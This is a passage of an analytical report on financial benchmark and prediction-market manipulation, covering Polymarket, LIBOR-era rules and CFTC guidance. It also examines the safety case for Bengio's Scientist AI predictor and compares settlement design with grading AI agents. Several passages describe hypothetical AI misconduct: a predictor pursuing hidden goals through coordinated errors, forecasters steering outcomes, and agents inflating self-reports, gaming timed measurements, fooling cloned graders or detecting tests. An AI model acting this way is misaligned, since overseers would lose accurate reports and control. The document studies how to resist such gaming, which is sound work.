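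The scaffold also uses the predictor as a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than staying silent, would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% probability that they would, but also a 30% probability that answering would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction.

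This assumes that giving no answer is safe, but it can be dangerous when the question is whether a hurricane is coming. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

### The safety argument

The guardrail is only as good as its predictor, which will never match the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a *dangerous* predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, taken together, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering.

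The analysis covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. In its example, a predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make healthy users ill. For this to happen, the predictor would have to repeatedly rate harmful replies as safe, across many users.

They then sort all possible predictors into *loss bands*, each holding predictors that disagree with the posterior by about the same total amount. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most *C* times *R*. The model has to be in one of the bands, so

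$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the bound would be 1, which gives no protection. The theorem is simple algebra, and how much protection it gives depends on the sizes of *C* and *R*.

#### Are dangerous predictors rare?

For the chatbot, Bengio and colleagues imagine 100 risky turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

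$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the rarity depends heavily on independence. If a single flaw, such as underrating slow emotional manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. A neural network uses the same parameters for similar questions, so its errors on them are likely to occur together.

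An appendix makes a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. Suppose a band's errors point in random directions across 10,000 questions, and 100 of those questions matter for some harm. On average, those 100 account for 1% of the total squared error. The chance that they account for 10% or more is below one in 10³¹³, by the appendix's formula. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises, which is the same problem as the bad habit.

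#### Does training seek them out?

The case for a small *C* is that nothing in training directly selects for dangerous predictors. Training could make them more common only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as coherence or a good fit to the data.

Planning is the most obvious way such an accident could happen. A model that predicts people well may need something like the ability to plan, and that ability might come to serve a goal of the model's own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a model would still have to get a coordinated set of answers wrong, which the loss penalises and which should be rare in every band. But a single goal could coordinate thousands of errors. The objection therefore applies to both *R* and *C*, and a small *R* can't be relied on to make up for a large *C*.

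Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random initialisation also hardly ever produces an accurate predictor, so the low-loss bands where a finished model would be are hard to sample.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
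| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, if a suitable *C* exists |
| *R* is small | Argued, not established for any particular harm |
| *C* is small | Argued from the lack of a reward for consequences |
| Training gets close to the posterior | Assumed |
| The guardrail works well enough when the predictor is exact | Assumed |

A weaker result does not require *C* to be small. If training approaches the posterior, the system becomes as safe as the posterior with its guardrail. This result gives no protection earlier in training, and it still depends on the last two assumptions in the table. Many releases that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

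In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero fairly described the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Its claim in the same statement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety is harder to accept, because the best evidence of how people respond to forecasts comes from forecasts in use, and the rule stops developers from using that evidence to choose between checkpoints.

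### Limits and objections

The argument concerns only goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse honest answers, data chosen to mislead, or interactions between predictors.

It also leaves out agents built on top of the predictor, which may be where most of the demand is. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes installing a software patch, while the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new vulnerability. The predictor would have no stake in whether the patch is approved, though the agent may have a strong one. The estimate is only useful if the agent can't tamper with the information the predictor receives, and Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one of several controls.

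A model may also contain information that doesn't appear in its written output. Scientist AI includes an *explainer*, a companion model that proposes written statements relevant to a question. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer, so a written reason that doesn't support the conclusion should be penalized in training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, because some of what the network represents may never appear in a statement. They argue that any harm from this hidden information would still require a coordinated pattern of errors, an argument that again relies on such patterns being rare.

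*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, raises two other objections. One is that an AI asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The 2026 design partly addresses this, because the predictor returns probabilities instead of plans and the guardrail can withhold them. But a user could still ask about one plan after another until a dangerous one scored well.

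The post's other objection is that a system can't learn causes without acting, because the same correlations fit many causal explanations. A commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects and that what people say about causes is usually right. The author answered that an AI relying on this would only be indexing human knowledge.

The objection has some force when it comes to the effects of a predictor's forecasts. If nobody has published a forecast of a release, no dataset can show how managers react to such a forecast. But the predictor doesn't have to run experiments itself to get this data. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers set up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the data.

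### Past questions and live questions

A simple way to keep a forecaster's influence out of training is to ask only about events that are already over. For example, a forecaster given the records of a 2025 project up to April and asked whether it shipped by June can't change the answer. The response function is flat, meaning the outcome doesn't depend on the prediction, so even a policy gradient method can't reward the forecaster for steering the outcome. The choice of training method does matter for *live* questions, whose answers are still open.

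| | Training treats each outcome as given | Training strengthens whatever scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Past questions | Rewards accuracy only | Rewards accuracy only |
| Live questions | Tends towards a fixed point | Rewards steering as well |

A question about the past is safe from the forecaster's influence only if somebody has already recorded the answer. If an AI judge reads the forecast before deciding today whether a 2025 release counted as finished, the forecaster can still influence the result.

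A model's answers to past questions also don't show how it will behave when its forecasts can influence the outcome. One forecaster might report its beliefs, while another gives whatever answer it expects to score well. Both do best on past questions by being accurate, so training on those questions doesn't favour either. Only the second would exaggerate once managers started reading its forecasts. Nothing in the training used by Bengio and colleagues favours this second kind of forecaster, but the training doesn't select against it either.

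### When the next model learns from the last one's effects

Bengio and colleagues keep the dataset fixed during each training run, but allow developers to record what happened after a deployment and add it to the data for the next model. They point out that training does not reward the current model for shaping that later data, because it uses only data that already exists.

A milder form of the loop remains. A first model, trained on releases for which the managers saw no forecast, forecasts 45%, and their reaction raises the chance to 54%, as it did with the counterfactual oracle. If the next dataset lists the outcomes without the forecasts, the second model forecasts 54%, the chance becomes 57.6%, and later forecasts climb towards 60%. This is repeated retraining in which each step is a whole model. It rewards no model for its influence, but it can also settle on a bad fixed point, as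 the retrained radiotherapy model did.

Recording the forecasts helps a great deal. If the data include the managers reading a forecast of 45% before 54% of the releases shipped, the next model can begin to learn how managers respond to forecasts. For Scientist AI, a published forecast is another communication act to record. The formal definition of invariance doesn't help here, because it relabels only the future, and by the second run the first model's effects are in the past.

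Developers can reintroduce a reward for influence if they use results from deployment to decide which kind of model to build next. Suppose a company runs two designs for a year, each on thousands of releases, then drops the one whose forecasts came true less often. Even if every training run followed the rule, the company has compared the designs in a way the rule forbids for checkpoints.

The company could avoid this by comparing designs on past questions, or on live forecasts that it sealed until the outcome was known. Its customers probably wouldn't avoid it, because they would tend to move to whichever supplier's forecasts came true most often, and a rule about training doesn't apply to them.

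## Designing a settled number that is hard to move

Whoever computes the settled number can make it harder for a system to move, even when nobody can remove the system's stake. They can do this by choosing which trades, graders or moments count, and how heavily.

### How much weight each trade should get

Zhang's model takes the settlement rule as given and works out how traders will exploit it. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, start from the other side and ask which rule the benchmark's administrator should choose. The administrator sees the price and size of every trade but can't tell which trades are honest, and has no power to fine or reward anyone. All it can do is choose weights *w* for the prices *p*:

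$$\text{benchmark} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The aim is to make the average squared error as small as possible, given that manipulators will respond to the weights.

Suppose a wheat benchmark uses ten trades totalling 1,000 tonnes. One of them is a dealer's purchase of 10 tonnes, and she also holds 500 contracts that each pay the benchmark price. If she overpays by $1 a tonne, she loses $10 on the purchase. If the benchmark is a simple average of the ten prices, it rises by 10 cents and her contracts gain $50. In a *volume-weighted average*, where each price counts in proportion to the size of the trade, her purchase has a weight of only 1%. The benchmark then rises by one cent and her contracts gain $5, which is less than the $10 she overpaid.

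Under a simple average, she can also gain by splitting the purchase. If she buys the same 10 tonnes in ten separate trades, she accounts for 10 of 19 prices. Overpaying still costs her $10, but it now raises the benchmark by 53 cents and earns her $263. Splitting doesn't change a volume-weighted average. Traders would gain by splitting trades if weights rose more slowly than size, and by combining them if weights rose faster. An earlier version of the paper, Duffie and Dworczak (2014), *Robust Benchmark Design*, shows that when the administrator can't detect or deter splitting, the volume-weighted average is the best of the weighted averages that are right on average.

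If the administrator can rule out splitting, the best weights instead rise with trade size and level off for large trades, so that a bank with an unusually large position can't dominate the benchmark. The smallest trades should get almost no weight because distorting them is cheap, as Duffie and Dworczak explain in a summary of their work, *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014). They cite oil traders who reportedly sold a small amount at a loss to bring down the published price, then bought shiploads at that price.

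#### What the weights cost in precision

Volume weighting can waste information from honest trades. Suppose one trade is for 910 tonnes and nine are for 10 tonnes each, and all ten prices are equally good guides to the value of wheat. A simple average has a tenth of the error variance of a single price. The volume-weighted average has 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.83 of the single price's variance, so it is only slightly more accurate than one price.

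Duffie and Dworczak also find that it is usually impossible to remove manipulation entirely. The wheat example shows why. Distorting a trade of *s* tonnes by a dollar costs *s* dollars and earns a dealer with *c* contracts *cw* dollars, so she has no reason to do it only if

$$w \le \frac{s}{c}$$

The weights must add up to 1, so this can hold for every trade only if the total volume is at least *c*. At the Houston Ship Channel, contracts covered more than 50 times as much gas as the trades behind the benchmark, so a firm with more than about a fiftieth of the contracts would have had a reason to manipulate the benchmark whatever the weights.

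Duffie and Dworczak show that even when an administrator could remove all manipulation, tolerating occasional distortion gives a more accurate benchmark, because the weights that remove every incentive to manipulate make poor use of the honest prices.

### Mean, trimmed mean or median

Their analysis covers only weights that depend on a trade's size, so it leaves out rules that discard or discount extreme values, as LIBOR's trimmed average did. Suppose five reviewers would honestly grade a product 71, 73, 74, 75 and 77. The mean, the median (the middle grade) and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest grades are all 74. Suppose the first reviewer, who has a stake in the product, then reports 100 instead of 71.

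| Rule | Honest result | One grade corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 75.3 | 84 | 92.3 |
| Median | 74 | 75 | 77 | 100 |

In the last two columns, the reviewers who would have given 73 and 74 also report 100. The median barely changes when one or two reviewers are corrupt, but three corrupt reviewers can set it to any score they choose.

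Whether this makes the median the best choice depends on the kind of cost a manipulator faces. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A *variable cost* grows with how far the manipulator moves each input, as when pushing a price further requires buying more wheat. A *fixed cost* is the same for each altered input however far it moves, like a flat bribe. Hernando-Veciana defines one benchmark as better than another if the cheapest way of moving it to any given target costs more.

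Suppose the product's developer wants to raise the result from 74 to 78. The table compares a variable cost, equal to the square of each change, with a flat fee of 1 per altered grade.

| Rule | Cheapest manipulation, variable cost | Cheapest manipulation, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | about 50 | 2 |
| Median | 26 | 3 |

Under the variable cost, the developer's best way to move the mean is to raise all five grades by 4 points, while moving the median only requires raising the top three to 78. Under the flat fee, changing one grade to 91 is enough to move the mean, but moving the median requires changing three grades.

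Hernando-Veciana proves that, for large collections of prices spread evenly around their true value, the mean is best when fixed costs are negligible and the median is best when variable costs are negligible. The mean is best in the first case because, if small changes are disproportionately cheap, the cheapest way to raise it by 4 is to raise every price by 4. That also raises the median, and any other reasonable measure of the centre, by 4, so moving any of them that far costs the same or less. Assuming that all the honest prices are identical, he also finds that a trimmed mean is best when both costs matter, and that the administrator should trim more as fixed costs become more important.

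He suggests that this explains why traditional financial benchmarks mostly use means, while price feeds for *smart contracts* (programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically) often use medians. Altering any price on a blockchain requires paying a fee to include a transaction, but some lending tools let a trader borrow enough to move the price a long way at almost no extra cost. Large sums can depend on these feeds. One trader spent $10 million inflating the price that the lending platform Mango Markets used to value a token, then borrowed and withdrew over $116 million against the token and defaulted.

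A median is also less precise than a mean when everyone is honest. With many independent, normally distributed errors, its error variance is about 57% higher. Hernando-Veciana shows that if some inputs are harder to manipulate than others, a mean should weight each input in proportion to how hard it is to move a little further, whereas the best median still counts all inputs equally.

### Counting more trades in Chicago

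Including more trades in the settlement price also dilutes a manipulator's influence. Until 25 June 2012, the Chicago Board of Trade set the daily settlement price of corn futures from trades made on its trading floor in the final minute. It then began to include electronic trades from the same minute. In *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close*, CFTC economists Onur and Reiffen (2018) compared trading before the change, from March to June, with trading after it, until October.

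Holders of futures pay or receive cash each day according to the settlement price, so they had a reason to push prices on the floor at the close. Under the old rule, 12% of the day's floor trading took place in the final minute, compared with about 4.5% of electronic trading. The floor handled around a tenth of all trading over the day but more than 30% in that minute. After the rule changed, the floor's share of trading in the final minute fell below 13%.

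That fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Traders who only wanted to buy at the settlement price, to match a contract, would also have needed to trade on the floor under the old rule and could have moved to the electronic market under the new one. The records of 208 active floor traders help to distinguish such trading from manipulation. Under the old rule, traders who entered the final minute holding 2,000 contracts that gained from high prices were selling in about 49% of their floor trades, compared with 57% for traders with an equally large position that gained from low prices. So traders leaned towards trades that would push the price in their favour, and more strongly on Fridays, when the settlement price determined how much cash they had tied up over the weekend. The pattern was reversed on the electronic market, where trades didn't count towards the settlement price.

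The settlement price also became steadier. The standard deviation of the price change within the final minute fell from 5.7 cents to 1.5. The share of days on which the price moved one way at the close and the other way by the next morning fell from 57.3% to 48.7%, as one would expect if fewer traders were pushing the price. Onur and Reiffen report the second drop as statistically significant, but with only about 80 trading days before the change and 80 after, it could easily be chance if each day counts as one observation. The exchange also moved the closing minute from 1:14 to 1:59 p.m. on the same date, which may account for some of the differences.

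### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

A much larger test came in 2026 from Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events. On 12 February, it launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new one opens every five minutes, day and night. The contract settled on a single price at the closing instant, which a service called Chainlink computed by combining prices from many exchanges. (Such services are also called oracles, though they have nothing to do with the question-answering AI systems described earlier.)

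In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for traders who bought the contract and then bought or sold Bitcoin just before the close to make the contract pay out. They used every Polymarket trade, which a public blockchain records, and every Bitcoin trade on Binance, the largest exchange. Their main measure is *net order flow*, the difference between the value of aggressive buying and aggressive selling. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each period was about 50% higher than in the months before any such contract existed.

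Order flow at the close rose most when a push to the Bitcoin price could decide the outcome. In about 6% of periods, the contract's price ten seconds before the close implied a chance between 40% and 60%. The rise in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in those periods as in the others. In the ten seconds after the close, the Bitcoin price reversed about a quarter of its last move in the near-even periods and a tenth in the rest.

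Binance is a far bigger market than Polymarket. In a typical five minutes, people trade $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance and about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket. But a manipulator only has to outweigh other traders for a few seconds, and in half of all periods the price of Bitcoin ended within 0.066% of where it started.

#### Pushes that changed the outcome

Dai and colleagues looked for the periods most likely to contain a push by dividing the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical flow in a ten-second window earlier in the same period. They classed the top tenth, 1,613 periods with ratios of at least 16, as manipulated. The measure doesn't use the contract's price or result, so a period can't be classed as manipulated just because somebody won a surprising bet.

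When one side's market-implied chance of winning was at least 90% ten seconds before the close, that side lost 1% of the time in normal periods and 34% of the time in periods when manipulation pushed against it. When the contract was near even, the underdog had a 65% chance of winning if manipulation pushed against the favourite, compared with 41% normally.

Some of that difference may not be manipulation. If real news moves Bitcoin sharply in the last ten seconds, the move will bring one-sided trading and also upset the favourite, and selecting the largest bursts of trading will select such moments. Most of the price change also remained ten seconds later, whereas a push that carries no information might be expected to fade completely. This is weaker evidence against manipulation than it looks, because Pirrong found that the price changes after Optiver's trades mostly lasted as well.

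The data mostly contradict the more innocent explanation that dealers were hedging. A dealer who has sold many contracts might buy Bitcoin to cover the risk. But once one side is nearly certain to win, the contract's value hardly changes with the price of Bitcoin, so there is almost nothing to hedge. A push increased the underdog's chances most in those periods. Dealers' positions also built up gradually over the five minutes, while the Bitcoin trading came in a burst at the end.

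#### Who made the money

The researchers classified a Polymarket account, or *wallet*, as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they gained $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and professional dealers lost $0.6 million.

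The label depends on profit, so it will include some traders who were just lucky and leave out manipulators who failed. The data also doesn't connect any wallet to an order on Binance. The $8.2 million in profits doesn't subtract Polymarket's fees or whatever the manipulators lost on their Bitcoin trades, so it overstates their net gain.

Well-informed traders give little protection here because the contract pays on the pushed price, as with the gas benchmark. In Dai and colleagues' model, the push makes Bitcoin's closing price less informative. It also makes Bitcoin easier to trade, because dealers worry less that a late buyer knows something they don't.

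#### A longer contract

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled in the same way but had little measurable effect. Before the five-minute contract launched, order flow in the last ten seconds rose by about 7% at the closes where the fifteen-minute contract settled, but the researchers detected no effect on the size of price moves and no reversal afterwards. In their model, a push of a given size is less likely to decide the result over a longer period because the price has more time to move away from its starting point.

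This probably isn't the whole explanation. If Bitcoin's price moves at random, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. Tripling the period would make a very close finish about 42% less likely, but the fall from 50% to 7% is a reduction of 86%. The two effects also come from different months, and traders may not yet have learned the trick when only the longer contracts existed.

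### Averaging over a minute

In August 2026, Polymarket stopped settling its five-minute Bitcoin contract on a single closing price. It switched to an average over 30 seconds on 7 August, then to an average over the last 60 seconds on 14 August. The opening price, which the closing price has to beat, also became an average. A push confined to the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much, so it must move Bitcoin's price six times as far to have the old effect. If overpayment grows with the square of the push, as it did for the wheat dealer, that costs 36 times as much.

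Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days from 14 August.

| | Single closing price | 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in order flow in the last ten seconds, compared with before the contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Near-certain side loses when a push runs against it | 27% | 2.5% |
| Near-certain side loses in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 wallets in manipulated periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

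The researchers chose the 921 wallets by applying the same profit rule to the 79 days before the switch. This makes the last row weaker evidence than it seems. If many people bet at random, some of them will make $2,000 in the selected periods by luck, and that luck won't continue under any settlement rule. Only 323 of the 921 wallets traded after the switch. A manipulator could also have opened a new wallet, whose profits wouldn't appear in the table. One way to estimate the effect of luck is to pick wallets by their profits in one part of the period before the switch and check whether they kept winning in another part.

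The other rows don't depend on choosing wallets, and neither does another result, which may be the best evidence. Before the switch, the extra order flow was concentrated in near-even periods, when pushing the price could decide the outcome. After the switch, the researchers could no longer detect that concentration. News about Bitcoin would have kept arriving at the same rate in close contests, so a change in the reward for pushing the price explains this better than a change in the news.

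The comparison still has no control group. Bloomberg reported the first version of the study on 15 July, and some manipulators may have stopped because of the publicity. The chance that a side was winning also had to be measured a minute before the close under the new rule, compared with ten seconds before under the old one, so the two columns don't compare identical situations.

A possible weakness of averaging is that a manipulator could push the price at the start of the minute and affect the whole average if the price stayed where she put it. But she would have to act when the result was less certain, and other traders would have a minute to respond. The researchers found that some order flow moved earlier in the minute, though the shift was small and not concentrated in close contests.

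A longer window also makes the number less current, since an average over the last minute reflects the price about 30 seconds ago. In currency markets, banks promise clients the average price over a short window. The Full FX's *FX Fixes* reports research finding that a wider window lowers clients' costs but increases dealers' risk.

### Making voters risk what they could gain

Averaging can't settle a question such as whether two governments have signed an agreement, so somebody has to read the evidence. For many contracts on such questions, Polymarket relies on a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an answer by putting up a deposit. If someone challenges the answer, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it, and they may also hold the contract they are voting on.

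*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 market, with about $7 million traded, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes", others challenged it, and the final ruling was still "yes". When the vote is final, there is no independent check on voters who deliberately choose the wrong answer.

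Their proposal is to make voters deposit money that they lose if a later review finds that they voted for a wrong answer. For each disputed market, the system estimates *G*, the most that anyone could gain from a false result, using figures such as the value of outstanding contracts. If controlling the vote takes a share *a* of the total deposits *D*, the system accepts the market for voting only when

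$$aD \ge G$$

If a false result is worth $1 million and a majority decides, voters must together deposit at least $2 million, so that whoever controls the vote risks at least $1 million. Voters can still influence the result, but they no longer profit from doing so dishonestly.

Participants have to deposit money and check evidence, so the system also has to pay them to take part. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, Liu and colleagues found that 99% of the accepted markets would need a reward of at most about $120 under their middle estimate of costs, and less than $500 under their highest.

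The guarantee depends on how reliably reviewers catch false results. If they caught only half, voters would have to risk twice what they could gain. The estimate of *G* can be too low if a voter holds a related bet on another site. An honest reviewer must also be able to tell which answer was right, which is hard when voters disagree in good faith.

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, reduce each voter's influence instead. A contract pays $1 times the fraction of voters who say yes. With ten voters, one false vote changes the payout by 10 cents, whereas under majority rule it could change the payout by a dollar if the others were split. The market assigns voters only after trading closes, so nobody can buy contracts knowing that they will later vote on them. Trading fees fund a payment to each voter that depends on whether their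 answer matches that of another voter chosen at random. The payments are set so that voters do best by answering honestly if the others are honest and nobody has bet too much.

### Grading AI systems

Much of this applies to AI evaluation, though that is mostly an inference, because these studies are about markets. A company that grades an agent's work can often choose its settlement rule more freely than an exchange can.

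The company can start by removing thresholds where a small change in the result causes a large change in the payment. The Bitcoin price was worth manipulating because a tiny change could raise the contract's payout from nothing to a dollar. A bonus for shipping by 30 June has the same defect, since a one-day delay can lose the whole bonus. If the bonus instead shrinks a little with each day of delay, an agent gains little by moving the date by one day. The company could also replace a pass mark with a payment that rises steadily with the score, much as Freeman and colleagues replaced a majority vote with the fraction of votes in favour.

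Longer measurement windows help when good results are hard to fake for long. Suppose an agent maintains a website and its score depends on how fast the site responds. If the company measures the speed once, at a known time, the agent can switch off other services for a minute. If the company averages the speed over a month, the agent has to keep the site fast for most of the month, which is what the company wanted. But repeating a false statement is no harder than making it once, so averaging an agent's own daily progress reports would not stop it from exaggerating every day.

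Settling at a random moment requires less measurement than measuring constantly. Dai and colleagues suggest a randomised close as one remedy for contracts like Polymarket's. If the contract settles at a random second in the last minute, a ten-second push has a one in six chance of covering that second. The push shifts the settlement price by the same expected amount as it would if the contract settled on a 60-second average, but it leaves the manipulator a one in six chance of the full effect. If a push costs $4,000 whether or not it succeeds, and success is worth $30,000, the manipulator's expected gain is $1,000. With a 60-second average, the same push would fail unless the outcome was already extremely close. A random check on an AI system works only if the system can't detect when it is happening, and models sometimes detect tests.

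Several measurements are better than one if they fail for different reasons. A company could combine a hidden set of tests, a human reviewer and a grading model from another developer, and weight each by how hard it is to fool. On Hernando-Veciana's reasoning, the agent's own report would get very little weight, because the agent can inflate it with almost no effort.

Copies of one model don't count as separate measurements in this sense. If each grader's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* grades has error variance

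$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If five independent graders each have an error variance of σ², their average score has an error variance of 0.2σ². With five copies of one grader whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.84σ², and even a hundred copies would only reduce it to 0.80σ².

Deliberate manipulation makes the problem worse. A median is hard to move when the manipulator must corrupt each input separately, but an agent that finds a phrase or coding style that fools one copy of a grader can use it to fool all the others. In the five-reviewer example, the effort needed to corrupt one grade would corrupt all five, and the median would give no more protection than a single reviewer. The payments proposed by Freeman and colleagues would fail for a similar reason, because copies of a model will tend to match each other's answers whether or not the answers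 are right.

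## Separating roles, limiting stakes and proving manipulation

Taking the median of five grades gives little protection if all five graders gain from the same result. The overseer then has to change who grades or how much they stand to gain, and needs a way to show that a grader has cheated. Financial regulators have written rules for all three, many of them since the LIBOR cases.

### The benchmark principles

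The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is an association of national market regulators. In July 2013, a year after Barclays settled, it published 19 principles for *administrators*, the organisations that run benchmarks. *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) deals with stakes most directly in its rule that administrators should not reward staff, directly or indirectly, for the level of a benchmark they help determine. The rule still allows a bonus for accuracy, which can reward steering if the employee can influence what the benchmark measures.

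Another principle ranks the information that should go into a benchmark:

1. The submitter's own completed trades with independent parties
2. Other completed trades in the same good
3. Completed trades in related markets
4. Firm bids and offers, which another trader could accept
5. Other market information and expert judgement

False information generally costs less to supply further down the list. A dealer has to spend money to distort a completed trade and risks having a false bid accepted, but can give a false opinion for free. The order is only a default, and IOSCO accepts that in a quiet market a firm bid may be a better guide than a single odd trade.

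The hardest question was whether traders should be allowed to submit data at all. Some firms told IOSCO that small organisations couldn't separate their staff and that a ban would lose valuable market information. IOSCO still thought involving traders made conflicts of interest worse, but it compromised by treating submissions from trading desks as "disfavoured but permissible" if the administrator is satisfied that someone supervises and verifies them. The administrator should also look for other data that confirm what the traders report.

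IOSCO expects submitters to keep records for five years, including relevant messages and each trader's or desk's exposure to contracts that use the benchmark. Such records would have helped Gandhi and colleagues, who had to estimate banks' LIBOR positions from their share prices. IOSCO also expects an independent auditor to check the administrator, and the auditor should come from outside the organisation if conflicts of interest are serious. Administrators should publish a yearly account of how far they comply and explain any departures.

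The European Union's Benchmarks Regulation is binding law, unlike IOSCO's principles. *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters* (End, Haas and Leonard, 2026) describes it as a forward-looking regime. The regulation works alongside laws that punish market abuse after it happens.

Verstein argued that proposals to extensively regulate how benchmarks are made misunderstood how people manipulate them. Exchange-rate benchmarks, for example, reflected trades on a single venue during a two-minute period. A trader could bias the benchmark by buying aggressively there while selling elsewhere, without having to move the whole currency market. Rules about the pay and conduct of people who submit data for a benchmark don't restrain a trader who submits nothing. Similarly, an agent that knows which few tests decide its score can work hard on those tests and neglect everything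 else.

### Limits on what a trader may hold

A *position limit* caps the number of contracts one trader may hold. It reduces the trader's stake without affecting her influence, and it can be effective because the profit from manipulation grows with the square of the position. The wheat dealer with 10,000 contracts could gain $25,000 by pushing up the price. With a limit of 4,000 contracts, she could gain at most $4,000. If she put the expected cost of a fine at $5,000, she would leave the price alone. Without that risk, she would still profit from pushing up the price, but she would push it up less.

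The strictest limit would forbid everyone who trades a good from holding contracts on it. Zhang notes that this would remove the incentive to manipulate, but thinks it is impractical in most markets. A company that buys and sells gas, for example, has good reason to insure itself against changes in its price. American limits therefore exempt genuine hedging, so regulators have to decide how much insurance a trader needs. Zhang suggests that they treat a position much larger than the trader's risk as a warning sign. They could also use data on traders' bids to estimate how much noise manipulation would add to a price, then set limits or reject new contracts accordingly.

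For an AI system, the equivalent is a cap on how much of its reward depends on one number. In the earlier example, an agent that was the only reviewer of its own code gained 2 units for each point on the grade, and the risk of being caught limited its exaggeration to 20 points. If the company cut the stake to half a unit per point, the agent would exaggerate by 5 points, and its net gain would fall from 20 units to 1.25. But this works only because larger exaggerations are riskier. If nobody checks the grades, the agent has reason to give full marks even at half a unit per point.

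### Contracts that one person can decide

American law also tries to keep easily manipulated contracts off the market. Core Principle 3 allows a licensed exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can certify a contract's compliance itself or ask the CFTC to approve the contract. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that in either case, the exchange must give CFTC staff a detailed analysis of how the contract settles and how well it resists manipulation. The exchange earns fees from trading, so it has a financial stake in its own analysis.

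In March 2026, CFTC staff applied this rule to *event contracts*, which pay out if a specified event happens. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the staff singled out contracts that settle on what one person or a small group does, such as a referee's decision. The staff were concerned about "a heightened potential for manipulation or price distortion", as quoted by InGame.

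In September 2026, CFTC staff went further on contracts about whether a person will say a certain word, meet someone or attend an event. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*, reports that exchanges must now make a stronger case before listing these "mention markets". A speaker can easily settle a contract on a word by adding that word to a speech. Competition among traders does not prevent this, because nobody else can change what the speaker says.

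The presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the number. An AI developer could adopt the same rule. A team that wants to let an agent's own report decide whether the agent's work passes would then have to show why the agent can't or won't exaggerate. Without the rule, the arrangement would go unquestioned until someone found evidence of manipulation.

Some contracts are dangerous because they would pay people to cause harm. For example, anyone who buys a contract on an assassination has a financial stake in the killing. Under American law, the CFTC can prohibit contracts on certain activities, including assassination, terrorism and war, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a new rule on such decisions, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

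### People who can affect the event

Prediction-market companies also restrict who may trade. Kalshi, the largest based in the United States, opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). The company bars salaried campaign staff from its election markets. Its systems compare traders' names with staff lists in public campaign-finance records, and it searches social media and employment records for links between suspicious bettors and the event they bet on. It suspended three candidates for Congress for betting on their own races.

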